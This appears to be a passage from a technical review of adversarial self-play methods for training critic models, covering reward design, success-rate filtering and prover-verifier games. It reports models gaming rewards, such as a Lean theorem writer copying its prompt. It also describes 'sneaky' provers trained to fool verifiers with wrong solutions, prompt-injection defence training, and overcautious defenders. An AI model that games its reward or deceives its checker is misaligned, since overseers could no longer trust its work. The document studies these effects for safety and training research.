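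*CompassPlay* estimates the improvement without the extra training runs. For any example, one can calculate a gradient, which records how a small change in each of the model's weights would affect its error on that example. If two examples have gradients that point in similar directions, a training step that helps with one should also help with the other. The method works as follows:

1. The trainer chooses reference problems that represent the skills the solver should gain, and calculates the gradient g_ref of the solver's error on their correct solutions.
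2. For each new problem, the trainer calculates the gradient g of the solver's error on a verified solution.
3. The problem writer's reward is the cosine of the angle between the two, which is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they are opposed:

r = (g · g_ref) / (‖g‖ ‖g_ref‖)

Dividing by the lengths stops the writer from earning more just by producing problems with large gradients. In a test with one run of each version, removing the division lowered coding accuracy from 58.3% to 56.0%. Difficulty still matters, because only problems that the solver gets right on some but not all attempts can earn this reward.

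In the main experiment, the model wrote and solved coding tasks, while the reference set was 32 mathematics problems that the writer never saw. Averaged over three runs, *CompassPlay* reached 58.4% accuracy on coding and 50.4% on mathematics, compared with 56.9% and 47.7% for the difficulty reward. The mathematics gain is less certain than the coding gain, because the standard deviation across the three *CompassPlay* runs on mathematics was 2.9 points, about as large as the gain.

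Calculating the gradients makes each step about a third slower. A full run took 95 GPU-hours, compared with 71 for the difficulty reward. When each had a budget of 69 hours, *CompassPlay*'s advantage shrank to 1.0 point on coding and 0.7 on mathematics. At 40 hours, it was behind on both.

A second experiment shows how this reward can go wrong. The model had to write new theorems in Lean based on ones it had already proved, and the reference was the proof of the theorem in its prompt. The model learned to copy, and by the 75th round 96% of eligible theorems were near-duplicates of the one in the prompt, often with only the names changed. Multiplying the reward by a novelty score, which falls as the two statements share more of their symbols, kept copies below 0.5% for most of the run.

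With that correction, the solver needed 93 rounds and 40% fewer GPU-hours to prove as many theorems as it had proved in 150 rounds with the difficulty reward. The final totals were much closer, at 2,031 of 3,323 theorems with the correction and 2,010 with the difficulty reward, and each figure comes from one run. The reduction in computing is therefore more impressive than the difference in final totals.

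The method in *CompassPlay* needs a verified solution for every new problem. The paper did not train critics, but critic training would meet this requirement because the injector's edit already supplies the right verdict and the flaw's location. The reference set could be a few dozen natural errors with good critiques. The Lean result is a reason to keep those errors out of the injector's prompt.

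### Rewarding critiques that lead to a correction

*Hide and Seek with LLMs* (Zou, Wei and colleagues, 2025) adds a fixer to an injector-critic game. The injector writes a wrong solution to a mathematics problem, and the critic writes a diagnosis. The fixer, a third model that does not learn, then tries to correct the solution using the diagnosis. Whether it succeeds affects the rewards of both the injector and the critic.

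They combine a main goal with a secondary one through the formula

R(main, secondary) = max(main, 0.05) × (0.6 + 0.4 × secondary)

The critic's reward depends mainly on giving the right verdict and secondarily on whether its diagnosis leads to a successful correction. If its output has an acceptable format and length, it earns 1 for achieving both, 0.6 for a right verdict that doesn't lead to a correction, and at most 0.05 for a wrong verdict. This helps when the critic is far ahead. A critic that gives the right verdict eight times out of eight would normally have a silent group, but here its diagnoses can still earn different rewards if only some of them lead to a correction.

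The injector's main goal is a wrong answer, and its secondary goal combines the failures of the critic and the corrector. Working through the nested formulas gives these rewards for a well-formatted solution:

| What happens | Injector's reward |
|---|---|
| The critic recognizes the error and the corrector fixes it | 0.61 |
| The critic recognizes the error but the corrector fails | 0.76 |
| The critic misses the error but the corrector fixes it | 0.83 |
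| The critic misses the error and the corrector fails | 0.99 |
| The solution was right after all | 0.05 or less |

The injector can therefore learn to write real errors even while the critic catches them all. But the reward is highest for an error that is never caught, so this is still a win-lose reward, with more levels between winning and losing. It has no target difficulty and no penalty for an error that is too hard. Zou and colleagues also train the critic on the highest-reward error in each group of eight, which would make it harder for the critic to learn from an overpowering injector.

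In the experiments, a 4-billion-parameter model served as both injector and critic during 600 steps of training. Five models then tried to correct the injector's errors, first with their own diagnoses and then with the trained critic's. The critic's diagnoses raised their success rates by 16.8 to 31.4 percentage points. GPT-4o had the largest gain, from 35.6% to 67.0%.

These gains are weaker evidence of better error-finding than they appear, because the critic sees the reference answer and its diagnosis can help the corrector by giving that answer away. The test errors also came from the injector the critic had trained against. GPT-4o compared the trained critic's diagnoses with those of the untrained 4-billion-parameter model on 94 problems. It rated the trained critic's better on 22, the untrained model's better on 4, and the two tied on 68.

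The evidence about the injector is stronger. On average, the five models failed to correct 56.2% of its errors, compared with 38.5% for an injector rewarded by a fixed scoring model and 27.4% for one rewarded only for being wrong. With the fixed scorer, the injector learned to write reasoning that contained an obvious mistake or openly hinted at the error, and 94.6% of its solutions did so. With the critic and corrector in the loop, 92.6% of solutions avoided both that fault and the other common shortcut, reasoning correctly and then changing only the final answer. Feedback from actual attempts to find and correct errors made the errors less trivial, but Zou and colleagues did not test whether a critic trained on them gets better at finding natural mistakes.

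## Choosing which flaws to train on by success rate

A trainer can also control difficulty after the flaws are generated, without changing the injector's reward. The injector can produce any valid flaw, and the trainer uses a threshold on the catch rate to select which ones the critic trains on. The injector no longer has to learn to judge difficulty from one noisy number, but some compute goes to flaws the critic never trains on.

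The usual procedure has four steps:

1. The critic makes several attempts, typically 4 to 16, on each new valid flaw.
2. The trainer works out the catch rate from those attempts.
3. Flaws inside a chosen band, such as 20% to 80%, enter the training batch. The trainer drops the rest or finds another use for them.
4. The trainer repeats the measurement as the critic improves, because a flaw that was hard last round may now be easy.

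### From robot goals to language models

The idea predates language-model critics. Florensa, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Automatic Goal Generation for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, trained a simulated four-legged robot to reach many different positions. They trained it on goals it reached between 10% and 90% of the time, and trained a generator to propose more goals like those. The success rates came from attempts the robot had already made in training, so estimating them required no extra attempts. Any lower limit between 0 and 25% and any upper limit between 75% and 100% gave basically the same result.

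*DAPO* (2025), a training recipe for language models, uses the widest possible band of success rates. The model writes 16 answers to each mathematics problem, and the trainer discards the problem only if all 16 are right or all 16 are wrong. It keeps sampling problems until the batch is full. Without this step, more problems would provide no training signal as the model improved, and each update would be noisier because it relied on fewer problems. Adding the step raised a 32-billion-parameter model's score on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition from 42% to 50%, the largest gain from any of the recipe's five additions. The additions were made one after another, so the gain from this one might have been different in another order.

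Replacing the discarded groups seems to matter. In *Target Policy Optimization* (2026), about 90% of groups failed on every attempt at the start of training, and masking the silent groups without replacing them made GRPO substantially worse. One plausible reason is that the silent groups had helped steady the training. Those runs reused each batch for several updates and penalized drift from the model that had produced it, and this penalty applied even to silent groups.

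Resampling doesn't always help either. *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) found that it hindered further improvement once accuracy had peaked, around step 75. The paper's explanation is doubtful because it describes the filter as removing right answers from a group and leaving the wrong ones, whereas *DAPO* discards whole groups. The result may still hold, and resampling adds computation to each step.

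### How wide the band should be

Bae, Hong and colleagues (2025) compared bands directly in *Online Difficulty Filtering for Reasoning Oriented Reinforcement Learning*. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems, with 16 attempts at each, and varied only the filter. The last column below is a separate calculation that assumes the problems' true success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 100%.

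| Success rates kept | Successes out of 16 | Average score, five benchmarks | Groups sampled per group kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0–16 | 26.3 | 1.0 |
| Between 0 and 100%, excluding both | 1–15 | 27.3 | 1.1 |
| 10–90% | 2–14 | 28.4 | 1.3 |
| 20–80% | 4–12 | 29.8 | 1.9 |
| 30–70% | 5–11 | 30.1 | 2.4 |
| 40–60% | 7–9 | 29.9 | 5.7 |

The 20–80% band already gave nearly all of the benefit. The last three scores differ by less than one AIME question adds to the average. The narrowest band needed the fewest updates to overtake unfiltered training, but Bae and colleagues report that filling each batch with it took many more attempts, which could make training longer overall. With a 7-billion-parameter model, the average rose from 39.6 without a filter to 41.8 with the 30–70% band.

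Filters that removed only hard problems or only easy ones scored between 23.8 and 25.9, below using no filter. This is odd, because replacing all-fail groups should leave more mixed groups in each batch. Bae and colleagues attribute the lower scores to an imbalance between reinforcing successes and penalizing failures. Some of the gap is probably noise, since a single question can noticeably move the average, but all six one-sided filters scored lower than no filter.

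*QUBRIC* (2026) supports this on open-ended requests, where a judge model grades the answers. Removing its 20–50% filter lowered the score on hard prompts from 76.5 to 69.7. Moving the band had a smaller effect. In a separate comparison with a different evaluation judge, the scores were 71.2 for 20–50%, 70.3 for 40–60% and 69.9 for 10–30%. The 10–30% band, the hardest, left only 3,500 training examples instead of 8,000, so its lower score may reflect a shortage of data. *VeriGraph* (2026), which trains data-analysis agents, keeps tasks with a success rate of 10–80% over eight attempts, meaning one to six successes.

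Success rates of about 20–80% therefore look like a sensible starting range for training a critic, with the lower limit raised if the critic often rejects work by guessing. However, none of these experiments trained critics.

Measuring success rates takes little extra compute when the attempts also serve as training data, unless the trainer discards them. Measuring everything in advance takes a lot. *CircuitLens* (2026) needed 65,912 generations to make four attempts at each of 16,478 problems before training began. Predicting difficulty from the work itself takes less compute. *BuggyMLE* does this for code with a formula based on the size of the project, its internal dependencies and the size of the required fix. The formula explains 95% of the variation in average solve rates across eight coding benchmarks, and the size of the fix is the strongest predictor. But this result is for repair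 and uses averages over whole benchmarks. For a critic, size could have the opposite effect, since a large change is often easier to notice.

### Sending failed tasks to a teacher

In SWE-growth, Liang and colleagues sort tasks using a "teacher", a second fixer that never changes during training. They wanted one because, in their diagnostic, 79.4% of the fixer's 63 groups were silent: every repair attempt failed in 47 groups and succeeded in 3. The teacher, a stronger model, solved 17 of the 47 failed tasks, 9 of them at least twice. After 12 training steps on the teacher's repairs, the fixer retried five selected tasks, and three now had both successful and failed attempts.

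Three out of five is weak evidence, because a task with a true fix rate of 20% can easily fail all four attempts and then, without any training, has a 59% chance of producing both successes and failures in the next four. The fixer's successes on 722 real problems rose from 195 to 204, a difference that could easily be chance.

The full method routes each valid bug by comparing the two models:

| Fixer's attempts | Teacher's attempts | Use |
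|---|---|---|
| All fail | At least half succeed | The fixer learns to imitate the teacher's successful repairs |
| Mixed, when retried after that imitation | Succeed more often than the fixer's | The fixer trains on its own attempts by reinforcement learning |
| Any other result | Any other result | The bug goes into neither pool |

The injector earns 1 for a valid bug that enters either pool and 0 for a valid bug that doesn't. It loses 1 if its edit stops the project from running or does catastrophic damage, and 0.4 for most other invalid edits. An otherwise acceptable edit that breaks none of the target tests earns 0. This reward applies the selection rule to the injector as well, though it didn't work entirely as intended. After training, the share of bugs that the fixer repaired in all four attempts rose from 8.7% to 24.0%, even though those bugs earn the injector nothing.

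Liang and colleagues tested the fixer on SWE-bench Pro and on TerminalBench 2.1, a set of command-line tasks unlike those in training. These are the scores after the last of three rounds:

| | SWE-bench Pro | TerminalBench 2.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 27.7% | 11.0% |
| Self-play without a teacher | 29.1% | 13.1% |
| Self-play with a teacher, no gap-based selection | 29.9% | 14.7% |
| SWE-growth | 31.7% | 17.2% |

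The game with a teacher but no gap-based selection also kept the older injector reward, so the 1.8-point difference on SWE-bench Pro doesn't come from selection alone. A more controlled test started from the same checkpoint and changed only which mixed groups the fixer trained on. Training on all of them gave 31.0% in the last round, while training only on those where the teacher did better gave 31.7%. Most of the benefit may therefore come from simply keeping mixed groups.

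Refreshing the success-rate estimates mattered more in round 1 than in round 2. When Liang and colleagues kept the selections from before the imitation step, the round 1 score was 28.7% instead of 30.2%. The old list included only 58% of the tasks that qualified after that step, and 15% of the tasks on it no longer qualified. In round 2, using old selections lowered the score by 0.7 points.

The imitation step also helped mostly early on. Leaving it out lowered the score from 30.2% to 28.5% in round 1, but by only 0.3 points in round 2.

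The training runs need to be repeated to confirm these differences. Each score averages three evaluations of the same checkpoint, so it doesn't show how much results vary between training runs. The final scores of the three trained systems have standard deviations of 1.1 to 1.4 points. In round 1, the fixer trained on only 36 demonstration records and nine mixed groups, with 14 updates at a very low learning rate, which is remarkably little training for a 1.7-point gain.

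The teacher doesn't have to be the better model overall. One teacher solved 192 of the 731 SWE-bench Pro problems, fewer than the untrained fixer's 199. Yet training with it raised the fixer from 195 to 208 successes on the 688 problems that all the models completed. The strongest teacher (51.2%) produced a slightly worse fixer than the usual teacher (38.5%). Someone training a critic could plausibly use another critic of similar size as the teacher, provided it catches different flaws.

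### Flaws that every attempt misses

A critic may not need a teacher, because the injector's edit already labels every missed flaw for supervised training. Flaws that the critic misses on every attempt need checking first, because they include both impossible flaws and harmless edits. The *ZAYA1-8B Technical Report* (2026) traced stalled training to prompts that were too easy, prompts that were effectively impossible, and faulty checks.

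If the flaw is real and findable, a model that can see the edit can write the missing explanation. *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) does something similar with code. It runs the program, turns the result into a hint (such as the error message), and has a model write a critique from the hint. The critic learns from these critiques before reinforcement learning. *DeepCritic* (2025) also starts with supervised training, on about 4,500 critiques of worked solutions, then moves to reinforcement learning.

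Imitation may teach a critic to locate errors without teaching it to give useful feedback. In *RefCritic* (2025), critics fine-tuned on about 10,000 critiques typically identified where the errors were, but their feedback lacked specific guidance, and models that used it to revise their answers barely improved them. All three projects used supervised critiques as general preparation, not to train the critic on flaws it had just missed. The closest evidence for that use is Liang and colleagues' work with a fixer.

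The trainer can instead let the critic try again with a hint. *Learning to Hint for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives hints only when every attempt fails. A hint writer sees the problem, one failed attempt and the reference solution, and proposes several hints. The solver tries again with each, and the best hinted group of attempts replaces the failed group. A hint scores well if it leads to both successes and failures and if what the solver learns is expected to carry over to the problem without the hint. *Max Out GRPO Signal* (2026) reveals the beginning of a reference solution and adjusts its length until the success rate reaches a target.

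For a critic, the equivalent might be to name the section to inspect, then narrow it until the critic catches the flaw about half the time. The hint mustn't reveal the verdict. Correct work needs the same kind of hint, or the critic will learn that a hint means there is an error. The hint's content may matter less than it seems. *How Much Does the Hint Matter?* (2026) used short critiques of a model's errors to train it in financial reasoning, and found that the information in them was largely unnecessary. A trainer should compare informative hints with empty ones before adding a hint writer.

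The trainer can also store a missed flaw and test it again after the next round, which takes a few attempts.

Changing the baseline also lets the critic learn immediately from a flaw it misses in every attempt. *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO* (2026) gives each success an advantage of +1 and each failure −1, even when every attempt in the group gets the same result. With small groups, this reached 73.8% accuracy, compared with 28.4% when the advantage was the reward minus the group's mean. For a critic with two verdicts, a −1 on every "correct" pushes it toward "incorrect". That is the right answer for this flaw, but it also encourages the critic to reject everything, so this method depends heavily on having enough correct work in the batch.

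### How small groups misjudge flaws

With only a few attempts, many catchable flaws look uncatchable. The table gives the chance that every attempt misses:

| True catch rate | 4 attempts | 8 attempts | 16 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 41% | 17% | 3% |
| 10% | 66% | 43% | 19% |
| 5% | 81% | 66% | 44% |

*Reinforce-Ada* (2025) points out that a fixed group size systematically discards hard problems and narrows training to those of medium difficulty. It proposes spending more attempts on the harder ones. A simple version is to retry only the flaws the critic has never caught. Suppose that half of 100 flaws are uncatchable and the critic catches each of the others 20% of the time. After four attempts on each flaw, about 70 remain uncaught, and about 20 of those are catchable. With four more attempts on each of the 70, the critic would catch about 12 of the 20. This takes 280 attempts,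 whereas retesting all 100 flaws would take 400.

The benefit may be modest. When Liang and colleagues doubled the attempts per task from four to eight, the share of mixed groups on a fixed set of tasks rose from 49.4% to 55.3%. Full training finished at 32.0% with eight attempts and 31.7% with four.

Flaws that are too hard to catch reliably can also be selected by luck. A flaw with a true catch rate of 5% gets at least one catch in four attempts 19% of the time. If the trainer then draws four fresh attempts for training, the new group will contain no catches 81% of the time. Reusing the original attempts avoids this problem, but the update then depends on one lucky catch.

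Selection from few attempts is least reliable when the band is narrow. With four attempts, a 40–60% band admits only flaws that the critic catches exactly twice. That admits 38% of the flaws with a true catch rate of 50%, and 15% of those with a true rate of 20%. With 16 attempts, the figures are 55% and 3%. A trainer limited to four attempts should therefore keep every flaw that the critic catches in some attempts but not all.

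Weighting flaws gradually by success rate keeps a single attempt from deciding whether a flaw counts at all. In *AdvSim2Real*, Hashmi, Ranjan and colleagues (2026) train web agents against malicious instructions planted in web pages. They multiply each task's advantages by 1 − 2|p − ½|, where p is the estimated success rate, with a minimum weight of 0.1. A task at 50% therefore gets full weight, and one at 90% gets a fifth. They still drop new tasks that the agent never solves, though they note that zero successes don't prove a task impossible.

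### Keeping easy flaws and correct work

A success-rate threshold also changes the proportion of flawed work in the critic's training data. Suppose a batch starts with equal numbers of flawed and correct pieces. The critic catches each flaw half the time and wrongly rejects each correct piece 5% of the time. If it attempts each piece four times, 87.5% of the flawed pieces but only 18.5% of the correct ones produce mixed groups, which contain both successes and failures. If the trainer keeps only mixed groups, 83% of the remaining pieces are flawed. If it keeps only pieces with a success rate of 30–70%, which with four attempts means exactly two successes, 97% are flawed.

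Under group-relative training, dropping the silent groups doesn't shift the balance of the reward signal, because they contributed nothing to it. Using the narrower band does shift it, because that also discards groups with one false alarm in four attempts, which train the critic to stop raising false alarms. If the trainer uses an overall baseline instead, as Chen and colleagues do, silent groups still contribute to the signal, so dropping them shifts the balance directly.

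Correct work therefore needs its own quota and a looser rule, such as keeping every mixed group. The trainer should also keep testing the critic on correct work that it reliably accepts. Those groups provide no training signal for now, but if the critic starts rejecting such work, they will become mixed and train it to accept the work again. Continuing to test easy flaws protects against forgetting in the same way.

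Several of these projects mix in old or easy material for that reason. Florensa and colleagues replayed earlier goals, and Hashmi and colleagues combine new attacks with earlier ones and with clean tasks. Liang and colleagues included 16 replayed examples among their demonstrations in round 1. In a related run, their fixer solved 65 problems it had previously failed but still failed 44 it had previously solved, though some of these changes are due to chance.

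A simple way to keep the balance is to pair each flawed piece with its original, which is always available in an injector-critic game. *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (2026) uses such pairs to test models that check agents' work, so that a model that always gives the same verdict scores zero on fault families where the right answers differ. Chen and colleagues used equal numbers of correct and incorrect steps in their critic's first training examples, which is a reasonable default. If the false alarm rate on separate correct work then rises, the critic needs a larger share of correct work in its training.

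## Setting model sizes, update ratios and round lengths

Selecting flaws by success rate changes what the critic trains on. A trainer can also change how quickly each side improves, through the sizes of the two models, how much each trains before the game, and how they take turns during it. These settings should affect the injector win rate roughly as follows:

| Change | Likely effect on the injector win rate |
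|---|---|
| A larger injector | Rises |
| A larger critic | Falls |
| Training the injector before the game starts | Starts higher |
| More updates or a higher learning rate for one side | Moves in that side's favor |
| Longer turns before switching sides | Swings further in both directions |
| Shared weights | No fixed direction, because training one role also changes the other |

Few experiments have varied these settings one at a time, so most of the advice rests on a handful of comparisons.

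### OpenAI's Prover-Verifier Games

The fullest early study is by Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI. Its verifier is the critic and judges solutions to grade-school mathematics problems. The prover, usually a much larger model, is prompted to be either "helpful" or "sneaky". The helpful prover writes correct solutions that the verifier should accept, and the sneaky prover writes wrong solutions to fool it. The sneaky prover is therefore an injector that writes a whole solution instead of altering one step.

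Each round has two phases:

1. The researchers train the verifier on solutions already labelled right or wrong. In the first round, these come from the untrained prover. Later rounds mix in solutions from the provers of all earlier rounds, with equal numbers of right and wrong solutions from each.
2. They freeze the verifier and train the prover in both roles by reinforcement learning, using the verifier's score as part of the reward.

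Both models then go back to their original weights, and only the verifier's training data changes from round to round. The amount of verifier training also stays constant. A verifier from a late round is therefore better only because it has seen more varied attempts to fool it.

Within a round, the sneaky prover's solutions became steadily more convincing. In the first few rounds, its wrong solutions eventually scored at least as high as the helpful prover's right ones. Over later rounds, it needed more and more training steps to reach that point. This suggests tracking the number of steps as well as the win rate. If the injector trains until it succeeds, the win rate at the end of each round may look much the same, but the number of steps it took shows whether the critic is getting harder to fool.

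The sneaky and helpful provers shared weights, so the slowdown could instead have come from them holding each other back. Kirchner and colleagues checked this by training separate sneaky provers against the verifiers from five rounds, with three different rewards. These attacks also took longer against later verifiers. When the verifier had one hundredth of the prover's computing power, no attack on verifiers from after the first round worked within 8,000 steps. At one thousandth, two of the three kinds of attack kept working until round 4.

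### How far apart the two models can be

The same project varied the size of the verifier, measured by the compute used to pretrain it:

| Verifier's compute, relative to the prover's | Result |
|---|---|
| 1/10,000 | Training was unstable and produced weak provers whose solutions were hard to follow |
| About 1/1,000 to 1/63 | Training followed the usual pattern |
| Equal | The verifier did not become harder to fool over the rounds, and the provers were accurate but hard to follow |

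With the smallest verifier, the solutions could degenerate into nonsense. In one example from the paper's supplement, the correct answer is the age of a girl's father, 45. The solution repeats sentences about introducing useful notation and ends with the statement that he paid 385 dollars.

A verifier that is too weak may be unable to judge solutions, so its scores may reward nonsense. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that a verifier as large as the prover fails because the sneaky prover can more easily predict its mistakes. They also say that poor settings could be the cause, since they tuned the mixture of old and new solutions for a verifier with one thousandth of the prover's compute, then used the same mixture for the other sizes.

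That caveat matters because equal sizes have worked elsewhere. Chen and colleagues started their injector and critic from the same 7-billion-parameter model, and the critic improved. The very small verifiers also suited their project's aim, which was to produce solutions that a weaker checker could follow. Someone who wants the best possible critic has no reason to make it a thousand times smaller than the injector.

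Making the injector moderately larger than the critic may help. Bullwinkel and colleagues trained one 7-billion-parameter defender against a 7-billion-parameter attacker and another against a 14-billion-parameter attacker. Averaged over four tests, 16.9% of attacks succeeded against the first defender and 12.9% against the second. But the second defender also answered fewer harmless requests (88.8% versus 95.6% on one test and 93.6% versus 95.6% on another), so some of its extra robustness may come from overcaution, which in a critic would mean more false alarms. Each result comes from a single training run.

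### Separating solving from persuading

The original prover has to solve each problem and make its solution easy to check, and training for both can reduce accuracy. In *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, Kim and Lee (2026) split these jobs between two models. They first train a solver only for accuracy and freeze it, then train a translator to rewrite the solver's solutions so that a verifier can check them. In its sneaky role, the translator also receives the correct answer, so it can write a wrong solution without first solving the problem.

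They also weighted the verifier's training data so that each round's solutions count twice as much as those from the round before. By round 3, the newest translator supplies 53% of the data and the untrained one 7%. A round can end early, once a moving average of the verifier's scores for the sneaky translator exceeds the one for the faithful translator.

This game ran for all eight planned rounds. The reproduction of the original game stopped at round 4 because the sneaky prover could not match the helpful prover's score, even after eight passes through the data. The translator kept almost all of the solver's accuracy (56.9% compared with 57.0%), while the reproduced prover reached only 22.3%.

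The accuracy figures are weak evidence about balance, though, because the translator only has to copy the solver's answer, whereas the original prover has to find one. The reproduction also used different models and a different training algorithm from OpenAI's, and Kim and Lee suggest that the lack of room to reason before writing a solution may have hurt it.

Stable training also didn't guarantee solutions that were easy to check. In one problem, a library lent 42 books yesterday and three times as many today, and the task is to find the total. In round 8, the faithful translator calculated today's 126 books and gave the correct total, 168, without showing the addition. The sneaky translator wrote nearly the same steps but answered 126. A verifier could tell the two apart only by doing the missing addition itself. This is one example, and Kim and Lee didn't test how well people could check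 the solutions.

### Why extra critic training helped image generators

The update ratio is the number of training updates one side gets for each update of the other. Goodfellow and colleagues' original algorithm for generative adversarial networks allowed any number of discriminator updates per generator update, though they used one in their experiments. In *Wasserstein GAN*, Arjovsky, Chintala and Bottou (2017) used five. In *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule Converge to a Local Nash Equilibrium*, Heusel, Ramsauer and colleagues (2017) instead gave each side its own learning rate. They proved that, under certain assumptions, training then settles at a point where neither side can gain from a small change.

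Five discriminator updates per generator update helped because a Wasserstein discriminator estimates how far generated images are from real ones, rather than only classifying them as real or fake. More training makes that estimate more accurate, so a stronger discriminator gives the generator a more useful training signal.

An injector that receives only yes-or-no verdicts gets no such guidance. Suppose extra critic updates cut the injector's win rate from 10% to 2%. If its flaws are all equally hard to detect and it learns from groups of eight attempts, the share of groups with both wins and losses falls from 57% to 15%. The critic has become more accurate, but the injector learns nothing from the other 85% of groups, because every attempt in them has the same outcome.

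A graded score reduces this problem. Kirchner and colleagues trained their prover on such scores, which may be why they could train each verifier fully before the prover's turn. A trainer who wants to give the critic extra updates should probably train the injector on graded scores, although this carries the usual risk of magnifying noise.

*Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (Tava, 2026) uses the opposite ratio, with two attacker updates and then one defender update in each round. Over three runs, the typical attack success rate during training rose from 4.2% in the first three updates to 40.1% in the last three, and the share of groups with mixed results rose from 39% to 89%. Both increases are desirable when the attacker starts far behind, but Tava tested only one schedule, so the two-to-one ratio may not have caused them.

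The ratio also omits much of what determines an update's effect. In that study, each "update" is a whole training job with up to 64 optimizer steps, the attacker's learning rate is ten times the defender's, and the two sides use different training methods. Two systems with the same nominal ratio can therefore change the win rate very differently, so a trainer should judge a ratio by its effect on the win rate.

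Tava also set minimum amounts of data for an update. The attacker's update required at least 64 attempts with a nonzero advantage, and the defender's required at least four successful attacks. No update fell below these limits, so the study doesn't show how well they work. They are also very low, since with 16 attempts per group, four mixed groups out of 96 would be enough for an attacker update. Limits like these prevent updates on almost no data, but they would not correct a less extreme imbalance between attacker and defender.

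### Sharing weights between the two roles

When one model plays both roles, as in Wei and colleagues' injector-fixer game, the trainer can't give each role its own number of updates. The closest equivalent is each role's share of the training data. In Choi and colleagues' game, for example, the model makes up to 16 repair attempts for every four attempts at writing a bug.

They also compared shared with separate weights. These are the average fix rates across their four sources of bugs:

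| | Shared weights | Separate weights |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary self-play | 20.9% | 19.6% |
| Anchored Self-Play | 35.5% | 34.8% |

Both differences are smaller than the standard error of about 2 points, so sharing weights had no measurable effect. The self-play scores here are the same low scores that made it unclear how large anchoring's advantage is.

Sharing weights may still cause problems when the roles require opposite behavior. Kirchner and colleagues' helpful prover became less accurate toward the end of each round, and they suggest this may be because it shared weights with the sneaky prover. Kim and Lee saw a similar decline in their reproduction.

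Giving the injector and critic separate weights makes the balance between them easier to control, because the trainer can choose a different model size for each and freeze one while the other trains. With shared weights, the trainer can leave out one role's attempts, but training on the other role still changes the model that plays both. Separate weights require memory for a second model, though using small add-on sets of weights for each role can reduce this.

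### Warming up the weaker side

If one side starts far behind, training it alone first can bring the win rate into a useful range. Bullwinkel and colleagues do this for their attacker. When they started both sides untrained, the defender dominated. They attribute this to deflecting weak attacks being easier than discovering new ones. An injector could face the same difficulty.

They measured the effect of warm-up and of turn length by changing one at a time, with three training runs for each version and a fixed budget of 300 steps:

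| Training schedule | Attacks that succeeded afterward, average of four tests |
|---|---|
| Attacker warm-up, switching sides every 10 steps | 12.9% |
| Attacker warm-up, switching sides every step | 14.8% |
| No attacker warm-up, switching sides every 10 steps | 17.9% |

Warm-up seems to matter more than the length of the turns, but neither effect is certain. On the test with the largest gap, the success rate was 21.8% with warm-up and 32.1% without it, and the runs without warm-up had a standard deviation of 16.9 points. Warm-up may mainly prevent the occasional very bad run. All versions trained stably, including the one that switched sides at every step.

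An injector needs only enough warm-up to fool the critic sometimes. Chen and colleagues warmed theirs up with supervised examples of altered steps, and a trainer could also use a short period of reinforcement learning against a frozen critic. If that period is too long, the injector may learn tricks that work only on that critic.

### When to end a round

A round can end after a fixed number of steps or when one side reaches a target. Kirchner and colleagues trained the prover for 4,000 or 8,000 steps per round in some experiments, and in others ended each round once the sneaky prover's wrong solutions were as convincing as the helpful prover's right ones. They saw no qualitative difference between the two methods. A fixed length is simpler, but a target saves compute by ending the round once the injector reaches it.

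In long rounds, one side's work may develop a recognizable style. Kirchner and colleagues trained a very small model to guess which role had written a solution. By the end of the first round, it could separate the two roles almost perfectly, but throughout the last round it did little better than chance. When the roles are that distinct, a verifier can learn to spot the sneaky prover's style instead of its errors.

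The choice of reward affected this too. With a reward that prioritized being wrong over being convincing, the sneaky prover's solutions stayed easy to recognize, and the number of steps it needed did not rise consistently over the rounds. An injector that rewrites only one step has less room to develop a recognizable style, but the same test takes little compute. A trainer can use a small model to separate altered steps from natural errors, and shorten the rounds if it succeeds too easily.

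Several short rounds may also work better than one long phase for each side. In *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation*, Kim, Khalifa and colleagues (2026) trained a critic to help a writing model, the actor, revise its drafts. In each of three rounds, they trained the critic on 2,000 prompts and then the actor on 2,000 pairs of better and worse drafts. In the comparison system, the critic trained on all 6,000 prompts before the actor trained on all 6,000 pairs.

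The actor scored 76.7 on a writing benchmark after the three rounds and 76.0 after the single long phase. Human judges preferred the three-round version on 36 prompts and the single-phase version on 5, with 8 ties. However, this critic helps the actor instead of competing with it, so neither side can beat the other every time. The result supports updating each side's training as the other changes, but doesn't show how long an injector's turn should be.

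### Pausing the side that is ahead

A fixed schedule can't respond if one side starts to dominate. A trainer could instead pause the leading side when the average win rate leaves a chosen range and let it resume when the average returns to that range.

As an illustration, with invented numbers, suppose that a round of injector training raises the injector win rate by 5 points and a round of critic training lowers it by 7. When both train, the win rate falls by 2 points per round. The trainer chooses a band of 20–40%. If the average falls below 20%, only the injector trains in the next round, and the critic resumes once the average is back to at least 20%. (Above 40%, the injector would pause instead.)

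Starting at 30%, the win rate falls to 18% after six rounds. The critic pauses for one round, the win rate rises to 23%, and both sides train again. The result depends on how many recent rounds the trainer averages:

| Rounds in the average | Range of the win rate once the pattern settles | Length of the longest pause |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18–24% | 1 round |
| 3 | 16–26% | 2 rounds |
| 6 | 13–33% | 4 rounds |

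Averaging more rounds makes the swings larger because the average lags behind the real win rate. With six rounds, the critic keeps training after the win rate has fallen well below 20%, then stays paused after the win rate has recovered. A moving average like Kim and Lee's has the same drawback. Theirs gives each new training step a weight of only 2%, so on average it reflects scores from about 49 steps earlier.

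Using only the latest round avoids the delay but makes the measured win rate noisier. If the true win rate is 22% and the trainer tests 200 flaws, the measured rate will fall below 20% about 22% of the time and trigger an unnecessary pause. Averaging three rounds at that win rate cuts this to about 11%. A narrow band makes unnecessary pauses much more common. With a true rate of 30% and a band of 28–32%, a reading from 200 flaws falls outside the band about half the time, so the rule would keep pausing one side or the other almost at random.

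Testing more flaws in each round is the better remedy because it reduces noise without adding delay. A wide band and short rounds also help. In SPC, one round of critic training cut the injector's win rate by about 19 points, enough to move it almost all the way across a 20-point band before the trainer could react.

Pausing the critic also works only while the injector still wins sometimes. If nearly all of the injector's groups are silent, training it alone would achieve little, and it would need more warm-up or a weaker opponent. The trainer should check the critic's false alarm rate before pausing it. If the critic is ahead because it rejects nearly everything, pausing won't fix that, and the critic needs more training on correct work instead.

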